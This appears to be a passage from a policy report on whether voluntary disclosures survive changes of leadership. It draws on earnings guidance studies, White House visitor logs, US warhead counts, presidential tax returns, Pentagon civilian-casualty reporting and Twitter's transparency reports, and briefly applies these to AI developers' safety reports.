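*Is Silence Golden?* (Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, 2006) found instead that companies put more information in their earnings press releases after they stopped giving quarterly earnings guidance. The study covered only companies that had announced the decision, and Houston and colleagues say it measured disclosure by counting words. The coded statements are probably better evidence, because a press release can easily get longer without telling investors anything new about the future.

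Chen and colleagues studied only companies that publicly announced they would stop issuing quarterly forecasts, which let them measure how investors reacted. They found 96 such companies between October 2000 and January 2006, including 24 that switched to annual forecasts only. Share prices fell by an average of 4.8% over the three days around the announcement, adjusted for any surprise in the company's latest profits.

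At most part of the 4.8% fall was a reaction to secrecy itself. Most of the companies made the announcement alongside their quarterly results, and prices fell furthest where analysts then lowered their profit forecasts the most. Investors seem to have taken the end of forecasting as a sign of trouble ahead, and they were often right. The figure excludes companies that stopped without an announcement, since there is no date on which to measure a reaction. Companies with a longer record of forecasting were less likely to stop.

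### Separating a new leader from a bad year

Suppose the water company's lead readings rise sharply, the board dismisses the chief executive, and the quarterly reports stop two months later. The new chief executive may have ended the reports out of indifference. Or the bad readings may have led to both the dismissal and the end of the reports, in which case the old chief executive would have stopped them too. Researchers comparing companies with and without new leaders would attribute the change to the new leader in either case.

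Houston and colleagues found that 19.8% of companies that stopped forecasting had changed their chief executive or finance chief, or announced a change, in the preceding months, compared with 8.7% of those that continued. The odds of having stopped were about 2.6 times as high at companies with a change at the top. The ratio stayed at about 2.6 when the researchers controlled for falling profits, missed targets and poor share returns, so the bad results they could measure don't explain the link. They also controlled for the next year's profits, as a rough stand-in for trouble that managers could already see coming.

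A new leader raised the risk that a company would stop disclosing, but four out of five companies that stopped had no recent change in either job.

Brochet and colleagues looked at the two jobs separately and were less sure about the effect of chief executives. They found some evidence that poor share returns partly explained the drop in forecasting after a new chief executive arrived. A new board chair was also associated with a lasting drop, and accounting for this further weakened the apparent effect of the chief executive.

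They then looked at executives whom another employer had hired away. Poor performance is unlikely to have caused these departures, so they come closer to a natural experiment. Forecasts still dropped off after finance chiefs left this way, but there was no clear drop after chief executives did. New chief executives may have little effect of their own, or too few chief executives may have left this way for an effect to show.

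The evidence is clearest for the finance chief's pause, which is temporary, and weaker for the lasting change, which matters most for durability. A board that has already decided to stop forecasting may choose a chief executive who agrees, or wait for a new one to arrive before stopping. A rule requiring the chief executive to get the board's approval before ending a report would not help in those cases, because the board wanted the report to end.

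### Applying these rates to safety disclosures

The link between bad results and reduced disclosure probably extends to safety, because an AI developer whose new model does badly in safety tests has much the same reason to publish less as a company that keeps missing its profit targets. That reason exists whether or not the chief executive is new.

Other findings about profit forecasts apply less well to AI developers. Everybody can see within months whether a profit forecast was wrong, so a new finance chief has a good reason to wait before issuing one. A system card mostly reports tests that the developer has already run, so a new leader risks less by releasing it on time. Companies also issue profit forecasts on a regular schedule, whereas a developer that publishes only when it releases a model can publish nothing for months without missing a deadline.

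The rates are a poor basis for predicting what any one developer will do, because an average across hundreds of companies is useful when they decide more or less independently, and the forecasting companies did not fully do so. In December 2002 Coca-Cola announced that it would stop publishing profit forecasts. Of the 222 companies that Houston and colleagues studied, 63 stopped in the first half of 2003, just two of the study's thirteen quarters. The researchers attribute the cluster to Coca-Cola's example. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and they watch one another closely, so if one dropped its safety reports, the risk that others would do the same could rise well above any historical average.

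## Custom alone: visitor logs, warhead counts and tax returns

A new president can end a custom simply by not continuing it. Three American disclosures have rested mainly on custom: the names of White House visitors, the number of warheads in the nuclear stockpile, and the tax returns of presidents and presidential candidates.

### Visitor logs

The Secret Service records who enters the White House complex. Presidents of both parties used to keep those logs private. Bill Clinton resisted releasing them during the inquiry into his relations with Monica Lewinsky, according to the magazine Government Technology. George W. Bush's administration argued that the logs were presidential records and so fell outside the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from federal agencies. A federal judge ruled against the administration in December 2007 and again in January 2009, according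 to the Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group.

Barack Obama inherited this dispute. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *White House opens up visitor logs* that the campaign group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) had four lawsuits pending, two over Bush's visitors and two over Obama's. Rosenberg (2009), a Justice Department lawyer, set out a settlement in a letter to CREW on 3 September 2009. CREW dropped its suits, and the White House began publishing its logs. In *Opening up the people's house*, Eisen announced the publication on Obama's behalf as a "new voluntary disclosure policy".

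The policy covered visits from mid-September 2009 onwards. For Obama's first eight months in office, the White House released records only in answer to specific requests. Under the policy, it would publish visitors' names each month, 90 to 120 days after the visit, leaving out a small group of sensitive appointments such as meetings with possible Supreme Court nominees. The first regular batch, on 30 December 2009, contained more than 25,000 records, according to the National Coalition for History.

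Another group, Judicial Watch, sued for all the logs, arguing that the law entitled it to them. In *WH Releases More Visitor Logs Forced by JW Lawsuit*, it complained that the White House was choosing what to release and withholding tens of thousands of entries. A district judge agreed that the law covered the logs, and the Obama administration appealed.

The Obama administration won most of the appeal in August 2013. Garland (2013), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Freedom of Information Act did not cover records of visitors to the Office of the President, though it did cover the logs of other offices in the complex that are subject to the act. According to the summary in Justia's *Judicial Watch, Inc. v. United States Secret Service* (2013), the court reasoned that Congress had never meant to open the appointment calendars of the president and his closest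 advisers. The ruling meant that the act did not require the White House to release the president's visitor logs, which it was already publishing voluntarily.

In April 2017 Donald Trump's White House stopped publishing its visitor logs, citing security risks and visitors' privacy. Disclosure that rested on law was harder to end. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued that August over the logs of four offices, including the budget office and the science office. In a settlement of February 2018, the Secret Service agreed to transfer its logs to a White House records office, which would pass the relevant entries to the four offices.

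Joe Biden's White House resumed general publication of visitor logs in May 2021. The logs left out people who attended by video, and the pandemic had moved many meetings online, so they gave a less complete record of who met with officials than the earlier logs had. Trump's second administration does not appear to have continued publishing them.

### Warhead counts

On 3 May 2010 the Obama administration announced that the United States had 5,113 nuclear warheads in its stockpile as of the previous September. It also declassified the history of the stockpile back to 1945. Until then, the government had never officially revealed the stockpile's current size.

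The announcement created no duty to publish the next year's figure. The Atomic Energy Act keeps the count secret until the Energy and Defense Departments both agree to release it, and nothing triggers a release automatically. But anyone can ask, and the Federation of American Scientists, a private group that tracks nuclear arsenals, asked repeatedly. In the group's *Updated Nuclear Stockpile Figures Declassified*, the Energy Department's head of classification confirms that the 2016 release resulted directly from its request. That release embarrassed the White House by showing that Obama, who had called for a world without nuclear weapons, had cut the stockpile less than any other president since the Cold War.

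In 2018, Trump's first administration answered a request from the Federation of American Scientists, putting the stockpile at 3,822 warheads as of September 2017. A year later it refused. According to the federation, the Defense Department objected to releasing the new figure, but the Energy Department did not. Neither department gave the public a reason. The federation's *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency* lists some possible motives, including hostility to anything Obama had created, then suggests the reason may simply be "because it can". In its last refusal, the administration said only that the information could not be declassified "at this time".

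In October 2021 the Biden administration released the count for September 2020, 3,750 warheads, along with those for the two missing years. AFP (2021) linked the decision to Biden's efforts to restart arms control talks with Russia. The same administration then stopped releasing counts. Observers expected Secretary of State Antony Blinken to announce the next figure at a conference in August 2022, but he gave a rough percentage reduction since 1967 instead. The federation's *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* guesses that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was the reason. On 6 June 2023 a US ambassador had to repeat the 2020 figures at an international session on nuclear transparency, because the two departments had refused a request for newer ones that day.

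The US government refused again in February 2024 to release its warhead count. The Federation of American Scientists wrote to Biden in March, and in July the government published the September 2023 count of 3,748 warheads, along with the counts for the years it had withheld. The letter may have helped, but the government did not say so in its announcement.

Biden's administration released the last US warhead count, which is dated September 2023. The government has published no newer count, as far as the public statements of 2026 show. In May, Yeaw (2026), in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, claimed credit for openness about the stockpile "as recently as September 2023". Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, write that disclosure "largely depends upon the whims of the administration in power".

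In the gaps, the federation's researchers published their own estimates, based on budget documents, satellite images, treaty data and conversations with officials. Their stockpile estimates were 50 warheads too high in 2021 and 40 too low in 2024, errors of about 1%.

They did much worse on retired warheads waiting for dismantlement. The federation's *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* explains that the group had estimated the queue at 1,750 in early 2021, assuming the government was still dismantling about 300 a year. The pace had dropped, and the real number was about 2,000. By 2024 the error had grown, with the group's latest estimate at 1,336 and the government again reporting about 2,000. Outsiders could evidently track a total that barely changed, but they missed a slowdown in dismantlement, which happens indoors.

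The next warhead estimates will rest on less information. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which used to produce regular data on deployed weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) calls the general loss of openness among nuclear-armed states a worrisome trend. Britain said in 2021 that it would stop publishing its own numbers, and France followed in early 2026. The federation argued that Trump's secrecy had given Britain cover. That may be so, but Britain also raised the ceiling on its stockpile in the same announcement, which would have been reason enough to stop publishing.

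### Tax returns

In October 1973 a Rhode Island newspaper reported that Richard Nixon had paid less than $800 in federal income tax for 1970, on an income of more than $200,000. Nixon published his returns that December and asked a congressional committee to examine them. The committee's staff found that he owed nearly half a million dollars, including interest.

Gerald Ford released only a summary of his taxes. The next six presidents, from Jimmy Carter to Barack Obama, published their returns while in office. Every major-party nominee from 1980 to 2012 released at least one return, but there was no agreed number. Bob Dole published 30 years of returns in 1996. John McCain published two years in 2008, and so did Mitt Romney in 2012, after months of pressure.

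Trump published no tax returns in 2016. He said the tax agency was auditing him, although the agency pointed out that people under audit can still release their own returns. Two days after the inauguration, his adviser Kellyanne Conway said that he would not release them and that voters had not cared. Trump published none when he ran in 2020 and 2024 either, and there is no sign that he has released any since returning to office. Hillary Clinton released hers in 2016, and Biden and Kamala Harris released theirs each year they were in office.

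Although Trump withheld his tax returns, he did file the yearly statements of assets, debts and income that a federal statute has required of presidents since 1978. These statements give most amounts in broad ranges and do not show how much tax a president paid, which was the information that had exposed Nixon.

Attempts to turn the custom into law have failed. In 2019 California required presidential candidates to submit five years of tax returns to appear on its primary ballot. A federal judge blocked the law, and that November the state's supreme court unanimously struck it down under the state constitution. The US House of Representatives passed a disclosure requirement in 2019 and again in 2021, as part of a larger elections bill that did not pass the Senate. In December 2022 the House voted 222 to 201 for a narrower bill requiring the IRS to audit presidents every year and publish their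 returns, but the Senate never voted on it.

The missing returns eventually came out through an older statute, which lets the chair of the House tax committee demand anyone's return from the Treasury. The committee asked for Trump's in April 2019, the Treasury refused, and the dispute lasted until the Supreme Court declined to intervene in November 2022. The committee published six years of returns on 30 December. They showed that Trump had paid $750 in federal income tax for 2017 and nothing for 2020. The committee discovered that the tax agency, whose own rules call for an audit of every sitting president's returns, had completed no audits of Trump's returns while he was in office. If Trump had followed the custom, reporters would have had the returns years earlier, but they might never have learned that the audits were not completed.

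### Party, person and the cost of publishing

| Disclosure | Before Obama | Obama, 2009–2017 | Trump, 2017–2021 | Biden, 2021–2025 | Trump, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor logs | Withheld | Published from late 2009, with exceptions | Stopped, except for four offices under a settlement | Published again from May 2021, without video meetings | Apparently not resumed |
| Warhead count | Old totals only | Released from 2010, on request | Released in 2018, then refused | Released in 2021, withheld from 2022, released in July 2024 | No newer figure by mid-2026 |
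| President's tax returns | Published by every president from Carter on | Published | Withheld; Congress published them in 2022 | Published | None known |

Since Obama took office in 2009, the visitor-log policy has flipped at each of the three changes of party, with Democrats publishing the logs and Trump withholding them. Trump has been the only Republican president in that period, so the pattern could reflect either his party or him personally. Before 2009, Clinton, a Democrat, withheld the logs as firmly as Bush did.

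A change of party doesn't explain the history of the warhead count well. The government has switched between releasing and withholding the count five times since 2010, if the current lack of a release is included. Three of those switches, in 2019, 2022 and 2024, came partway through a presidency. A change of party explains the custom of releasing tax returns least well, because the custom survived all four changes of party between 1981 and 2009. In the statistics on executive orders, too, a change of party raised the risk of revocation by only a few percentage points.

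The timing of the decision probably explains more. Candidates decide whether to release their tax returns while they are asking for votes, often when an opponent has already released theirs, and reporters know to ask. Until 2016, candidates believed that refusing could lose them the election. A president who stops releasing visitor logs won't face voters for years, and few voters have ever looked at the logs. Only one small organization could be relied on to ask for the warhead count.

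Whether a custom lasts also depends on how much it hurts the leader who has to follow it. Visitor logs give reporters a list of lobbyists every month, whoever is president, but releasing tax returns hurts some politicians much more than others. Most presidents from Carter to Obama had fairly simple finances, such as a salary, book royalties and some investments. Romney, who had made a fortune in private equity, reluctantly released two years of returns, and Trump owned hundreds of businesses. The tax custom may have lasted for forty years partly because hardly anyone it would have hurt came close to the presidency. That is a guess from a handful of people, but if it is right, a long record of compliance is little help in predicting whether a custom will survive the first leader it would hurt.

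Trump's victory in 2016 also showed later candidates that they could refuse to release their tax returns and still win. Democratic nominees kept publishing theirs, perhaps because the contrast with Trump had become an advantage.

### Recovering what a gap hid

The stockpile figures are the best case of recovery, because the government kept counting its warheads while the numbers were secret. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives a total for every year from 1962 to 2023. But the public lost the chance to react in time. The stockpile grew by 20 warheads between September 2018 and September 2019, and the public found out in October 2021, after Trump had left office. It grew by 55 between September 2021 and September 2022, and the public found out in July 2024. The federation's *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores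 Nuclear Transparency* attributes such fluctuations to maintenance work rather than any decision to build up, but someone who had heard only a rumour of an increase could not have known that.

Biden's administration never published the visitor logs from Trump's first term, though in 2022 it let the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol see some of them. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 opens a president's records to public requests five years after the president leaves office, though some categories can stay closed for up to twelve. Since January 2026, anyone has been able to request the first-term logs. Such requests are a poor substitute for monthly publication because the logs are now up to nine years old and mostly useful to historians.

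Recovery also depends on somebody keeping the records. When Public Citizen sued in 2017, it asked for an emergency order to stop the Secret Service from transferring or destroying the logs, and the court had the agency keep copies until the case ended. The same worry now extends to presidential records generally. In April 2026 the Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and told White House staff to ignore it, according to *Presidential Records are Public Records* (2026) by American Oversight, a watchdog group. The group sued along with the American Historical Association, and in May a district court ordered the president's advisers and other key staff to obey the act. The administration appealed, and in August the case was still before the appeals court. If the administration wins, the visitor logs of 2025 and 2026 may not be kept for a future president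 to publish.

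## Orders, statutes and staff: reports of civilians killed by US forces

Barack Obama's White House published its visitor logs without creating any duty to continue, but on 1 July 2016 Obama signed an executive order requiring an annual public count of people killed in US drone strikes. In December 2017 Congress passed a statute requiring a similar report from the military. Both requirements were in force for the next fifteen months, until President Donald Trump revoked the one in the order. The military continued to send Congress the report required by the statute. This is about as close as the record comes to a fair comparison of an order with a statute, because the subject and the president were the same.

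### The count Obama ordered

Section 3 of the White House's *Executive Order 13732* made the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, or another official chosen by the president, responsible for collecting figures on US government strikes against "terrorist targets outside areas of active hostilities". By 1 May 2017, the official had to publish an unclassified summary of how many such strikes the government had carried out in 2016 and how many combatants and non-combatants had died in them. Another summary was due by 1 May of each later year, but only "as consistent with the need to protect sources and methods".

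The count covered strikes outside areas of active hostilities, which were then Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, so it included strikes in countries such as Pakistan and Libya. It covered strikes by every agency, including the CIA, which ran its own drone programme largely in secret.

On the day Obama signed the order, the director released figures for 2009 to 2015. The National described this as the first such disclosure in *US reveals death tolls from drone and air strikes for first time*. By the government's count, 473 strikes had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. Common Dreams (2016), a progressive news site, pointed out that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which kept its own database of the strikes, estimated far more civilian deaths.

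According to the official figures, non-combatants made up between 2.4% and 4.7% of the dead. Critics had reason to doubt that share, but they could calculate it because the count covered everyone the strikes had killed, including any civilians officials had wrongly classed as fighters.

The Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) reported 53 strikes for 2016. It came out in January 2017, as Obama was leaving office and more than three months before the deadline, so his successor could not withhold the figures.

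### A missed deadline, then a revocation

The next summary, covering 2017, and the military's first report under the new statute were both due on 1 May 2018. The administration missed both deadlines, according to *Trump Administration Stalls on Required Civilian Casualty Reports*, which the advocacy group Human Rights First published the next day. In it, the group's Rita Siemion warned that "watering down or rescinding" the order would be a huge mistake.

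The military's report arrived later that year, but the summary for 2017 that the order required never came out. The summaries had lapsed, and ten months passed before anyone officially ended them.

On 6 March 2019, eight weeks before another summary was due, Trump revoked Section 3 through Executive Order 13862 (Federal Register, 2019). The revocation takes one sentence. The findings before it describe the summary that Obama had ordered, state that the 2018 defence act "similarly requires" a report from the Secretary of Defense, and add that Congress had since expanded that report. They mention no fault in the summary and no harm from publishing it.

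Trump (2019) said a little more in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the Annual Reporting Requirement*, writing that the military's report was "more comprehensive in certain ways" than the summary, which had covered only some places and some kinds of operation. The rest of Obama's order stayed in force.

Another statute required Trump to send that letter. According to the *Reference Guide*, a history of the relevant laws by the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), the White House must tell Congress within 30 days of changing its legal and policy rules on the use of force. The letter is dated 83 days after the revocation.

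### What each report had to contain

The statutory report is usually called the Section 1057 report, after its section in the defence act for 2018. Congress expanded it in 2018 and 2019. The table compares the expanded version with the summary that Trump ended.

| | Summary under the 2016 order | Report under Section 1057 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Defense |
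| Agencies covered | All that carried out strikes | The armed forces only |
| Places covered | Outside areas of active hostilities | Everywhere |
| Operations covered | Strikes on terrorist targets | Any military operation |
| Number of strikes | The total | Only a list of operations that harmed civilians, or probably did |
| Combatant deaths | The total | At most, those in the listed operations |
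| Civilian injuries | Not required | Required |
| Classified annex | No provision for one | Permitted, but the public version must still cover every required item |
| Exception to publication | After the first year, the need to protect sources and methods | The secretary certifies in writing that publication threatens national security |
| Expiry date | None | Five years after December 2017, later extended to seven |

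Trump's letter was accurate but incomplete. In the report on 2019, which CIVIC (2020) welcomed, the military acknowledged killing 132 civilians and injuring 91 in Iraq, Syria, Afghanistan and Somalia. Obama's summaries had left out three of those four countries and never counted the injured. The statute also has a stricter exception to publication, since it requires a named official to sign a statement, whereas the order let the director simply decide that secrecy took priority.

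The public lost any account of the CIA's strikes, as well as the total number of strikes and the number of combatants killed. The statute calls for combatant casualties in the listed operations, according to the *DoD Civilian Harm Transparency Act*, a summary by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office of a bill to strengthen the report. The published reports on 2023, 2024 and 2025 do not include them. A strike is not listed at all if the military believes that everyone it killed in it was a combatant.

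Congress responded to the gap in December 2019 by requiring a yearly report on strikes outside areas of active hostilities, with estimates of combatant and civilian casualties. CIVIC records that the requirement ran only until 2022.

The statute unintentionally gave the White House its argument for ending the summary, although the report it required overlapped only partly with the summary. A legislature that wants to protect a voluntary disclosure would do better to write all of it into the law, or to state that the older duty continues.

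### An expiry date that may have passed

Section 1057 was never permanent. Under the U.S. Code (the official collection of federal laws) as it stood after the December 2023 defence act, the duty to report expires seven years after 12 December 2017. That date, 12 December 2024, came before the reports on 2024 and 2025 were due. CIVIC's guide, which runs to the defence act passed in December 2024, lists no extension.

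The Pentagon has kept reporting as if the duty still applied. It labels both of those reports as submitted "pursuant to Section 1057", and senators describe the report as a legal requirement. Congress may have renewed the section in a provision that CIVIC's guide leaves out. If it did not, the Pentagon sent its last two reports under an expired law, and did so more out of habit and because Congress expected them than the label implies. Either way, a successor who wanted to stop could have argued that the law had expired, but nobody in the department seems to have done so.

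### Late under both parties

The report is due every 1 May. The report on 2019 reached Congress on 6 May 2020, which CIVIC called commendable during a pandemic. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties In Connection With United States Military Operations* (2021), which covers 2020, went online a month late, on 2 June. Delays then grew much longer under Joe Biden. Judging by the dates in the reports' web addresses, the department posted the report on 2021 in September 2022 and the report on 2022 in April 2024, almost a year late.

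Under Trump's second administration, the report on 2025 reached Congress on 10 August 2026, according to Human Rights Watch. That was 101 days late. The report on 2024 gives no delivery date, though the estimate of its cost is dated 4 April 2025.

Section 1057 sets no penalty for lateness, so the Pentagon risks little more than complaints. Congress was stricter about a related duty, a 2018 requirement that the department write a policy on civilian casualties. When none had appeared by December 2021, Congress withheld a quarter of one operating budget for the Secretary of Defense's office until the policy came out. The department published it on 21 December 2023, more than five years after the 2018 law and after the affected budget year had ended.

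### The reports on 2024 and 2025

For 2023, the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2024) acknowledged one civilian killed and one injured. For 2024, the Department of Defense (2025) acknowledged two killed and two injured. The dead were a man hit in an air strike in Iraq and a child on a US weapons range in Syria, where two other children were injured. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was still assessing eight reports from outside groups that its strikes had harmed civilians in Yemen.

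The figures for 2025 are much higher. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (the Pentagon adopted that second name in September 2025) acknowledges that US forces killed 153 civilians and injured 243. All of these casualties came from three air strikes in Yemen during a campaign against the Houthi movement in the spring of 2025.

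| Strike | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 25 |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | 171 |
| Saada, 28 April | 68 | 47 |
| Total | 153 | 243 |

The statute was most valuable here. The Pentagon admitted to what Zahn (2026) called its "biggest civilian harm incidents in years" in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, while the leaders who had run the campaign were still in charge. The military also reviewed older cases. It added eight deaths from a ground operation in Iraq in January 2018 and one from an air strike in Somalia that April, for which it had previously acknowledged only the deaths of a woman and a child.

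The Pentagon's report shows signs of haste. Its table gives 68 killed and 47 injured at Saada, while the paragraph below gives 47 killed and 68 injured. Only the table's figures fit the totals. The report also misspells the Iranian nuclear site Fordo as "Frodo". Its estimate of its own preparation cost, $2,450, has the same date and reference number as the previous year's estimate. That date, 4 April 2025, is two days before the first of the three strikes, so somebody evidently copied it from the earlier estimate.

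The entries have also become less informative. A 2022 amendment requires the Pentagon to break casualties down into men, women and children and to give the authority for each strike. In the report on 2023, the military named the law under which it had acted. In the next two reports, it cited only "strike authorities against a declared hostile force". The report on 2024 identified the two dead as a man and a child, but the report on 2025 gives no breakdown of the 153 deaths in three strikes in Yemen. The larger number is harder to break down, and the military had not visited the sites.

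When the Pentagon finished its report on 2025, eighteen incidents were still open, fifteen in Yemen and three in Africa. The Pentagon did not explain in the report what had happened to the eight Yemen cases left open the year before, which may be among the fifteen.

### Independent counts and the people left out

Airwars, a British group that collects reports of civilian harm, counted at least 224 civilians reportedly killed in the Yemen campaign, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). That is 71 more than the Pentagon acknowledges. The difference may shrink as Central Command works through its open cases, but part of it exists because the Pentagon counts a death only after concluding that US forces more likely than not caused it.

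A larger gap in the Pentagon's count is the omission of people it does not treat as civilians. In 2025 US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the administration said belonged to "narco-terrorists". Human Rights Watch put the death toll at 221 or more by August 2026 and called the killings extrajudicial executions. The Pentagon's count includes none of the boat deaths from 2025, as CBS News reported in *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). In its report, the military says it found no civilian casualties in the region and refers readers to a manual for the definitions of "civilian" and "combatant".

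Obama's summary would probably have included these deaths. The administration called the targets terrorists, and the boats were far from the war zones listed in 2016, so the Director of National Intelligence would have had to publish the number of strikes and the number of people killed, whatever the government called them. The loss of the combatant figures, which looked minor in 2019, kept the whole campaign out of the annual count six years later.

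### The staff behind the figures

A casualty report depends on people who receive allegations, match them to flight records and video, and decide what probably happened. In August 2022, after press investigations of botched air strikes, the Pentagon adopted a plan to build up that staff. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be completed by the end of September 2025. One objective was to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which would train staff, advise commanders and keep records of civilian harm.

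Congress wrote the Center into law that December. Just Security's *Incremental Progress on Civilian Harm in the FY2023 National Defense Bill* predicted that the legal mandate would sustain the work under future leaders. The law requires the Secretary of Defense to operate the Center and publish an annual report on its activities. It sets no minimum for staff or budget.

The Center had about 40 people in January 2025. By the end of that September it had nine, seven civilians and two members of the military. These figures come from the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), which the law that created the Center required the department to publish. The report puts the reduction at about two thirds, but a drop from 40 to nine is more than three quarters.

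For more than a year, journalists had relied on current and former officials to report on plans to close or shrink these offices. The legally required report gave them official numbers, and *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) covered the cuts in July. The duty to report on staff made the cuts visible. Other organizations could easily do the same. For example, a water company that publishes lead readings could also publish how many chemists took them.

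By contrast, the casualty report on 2025 does not mention the cuts. It describes how the military assesses allegations in almost the same words as the previous year's report, so someone who read only the 2025 report would assume the same number of people were still doing the work.

The cuts also ended the Army's work on a single database for recording civilian harm. The database was due for first use on 1 October 2025, and the Army had completed three of five test versions when it stopped the funding. The Center began looking for a temporary substitute among the Pentagon's existing software.

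### What the inspector general found

The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May 2026 that the department had not fully met any of the 2022 plan's 11 objectives by the deadline.

Some of the problems behind that finding predate the new leadership. At least 14 parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified people, and the committee in charge did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024, under Biden. Still, in February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. By July the evaluators judged all 11 at risk because offices had stopped work.

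They stopped without being ordered to. In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolish the Center or shrink it drastically. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Center. As of April 2026 Hegseth had announced no decision. But one regional command had largely given up its civilian protection staff by March 2025, and an official at another told the evaluators that the command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. Staff left, the committee stopped meeting, and the Army cut off the database.

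The law therefore blocked a formal closure but did little to keep the programme running. The proposal to end it was enough to make officials act as though it had ended. Because Hegseth had signed nothing, critics had no decision to challenge.

The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have and to follow. The Center also lacked tools it needed for its legal duties, including the database, which was meant to serve three of the Center's nine statutory purposes.

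### The Pentagon's answer and its critics

The Pentagon says it is obeying the law. It partly agreed with the inspector general's recommendations but rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance. According to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, by a CIVIC staff member, policy chief Elbridge Colby argued that the department had named a senior official for civilian harm, as one statute requires, and that the Center still had full-time staff, as the other requires. The inspector general replied that the official must also oversee compliance with the policy, and that the law gives the Center specific tasks. Colby also said that the Center and the policy were under review and should reflect the current leadership's priorities.

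In its report on the Center, the Pentagon attributed the cuts to a "realignment of priorities and resources" and claimed that the Center had made progress on each of the purposes set for it by law. The claim has some basis, since during the year the Center trained 212 people, wrote a classified study of the Yemen campaign and built an archive of guidance for the rest of the military. But much of the training and planning took place before the staff left, and the Pentagon conceded that work on the database had stalled.

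Critics think the inspector general was too gentle. Wes Bryant, who led the Center's work on assessing harm until he was forced out in the cuts, told The Intercept that the evaluation was "whitewashed" and that the Center had become "a shell on paper". Bryant is not a neutral witness, but the Pentagon's own staffing figures are consistent with his criticism. According to CIVIC, civilian protection staff across the military fell to about a tenth of their former number, and Central Command's team went from about ten people to one. Congress provided $11.6 million for the work in the 2026 budget, compared with the $72.8 million the department had once estimated it would need. CIVIC could not establish how the Pentagon had used the money.

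CIVIC's staff member also writes that the inspector general found the Pentagon to be violating the law, a stronger claim than the evaluators' own wording, "may not comply". Ten Democratic lawmakers similarly told Hegseth in a July letter that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to comply, The Intercept (2026) reported.

Top military commanders also unanimously opposed cutting the programme when Hegseth polled them in 2025, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). By late August 2026 the department was considering partially restoring the programme.

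### What the statute held in place

The strongest evidence that the statute helped comes from Trump's first term. His administration missed the same deadline for two reports on much the same subject, then delivered the military's report, which Congress required, and abandoned the summary Obama had ordered. The comparison is imperfect because Obama's order covered the CIA, which had more to hide, and because the existence of the military's report made the summary easier to drop. But Trump could not end the military's report as he ended the summary, alone and in one sentence.

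The law also helped preserve the Center. Hegseth's subordinates wanted to abolish it in February 2025, but they had to ask Congress. When the department began to reconsider eighteen months later, there was still an office, a few experienced people and an archive to rebuild from. Bryant, despite his scorn, believes that pressure from Congress and the press kept what remained of the Center open. The statutes gave critics a legal requirement to cite, which they had lacked with the visitor logs. In May 2026 Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Secretary of the Army, "You are in violation of the law right now."

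But Congress had required an office and a document and left their quality largely to the people who wanted to get rid of them. It could have set a minimum staff, funded the database separately or had someone outside the department check the figures. These measures could still have failed, since an administration can leave posts empty and money unspent.

The report on 2026, due on 1 May 2027, will be a harder test. In February 2026 a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary US military investigation found that American forces were responsible. By May the US had carried out more than 13,600 strikes on Iran. That month Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators that Minab was the only case of civilian casualties he knew of. Airwars had recorded more than 300 cases. When a senator asked about reports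 of damage to other schools and to hospitals, Cooper answered, "There's no way we can corroborate that." If the next report lists only one incident in Iran, readers won't be able to tell whether the military investigated the others and ruled them out or had too few staff left to investigate them.

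## A new owner or a new political climate: company reports outside AI safety

When Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, the company was publishing a good deal of information voluntarily, and the European Union was about to require it to publish more. Its record since then is probably the closest thing to a test comparing voluntary and compulsory disclosure within one company. Companies can also cut their reporting without changing owners. In 2025, after a new government made it risky to publish figures on the sex and race of staff, many large American employers stopped doing so, often under the same managers who had published them before.

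### What Twitter stopped publishing

Twitter had reported twice a year since 2012 on the posts it removed and the demands it received from governments. On 25 April 2023, it instead published a blog post that gave some totals for the first half of 2022 and said it would not publish a formal report "in our previous format". The post reported about 53,000 legal requests to remove content and more than 16,000 government requests for user data. It named the countries that had made the most requests but gave no figure for any of them.

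Twitter cited "innovations in content moderation and changes in the regulatory landscape" as its reasons and promised to say more about its plans later that year. That same day, the EU named Twitter as one of 19 services subject to strict new reporting rules (Dang, 2023, *Twitter says removed more content in first half of 2022*).

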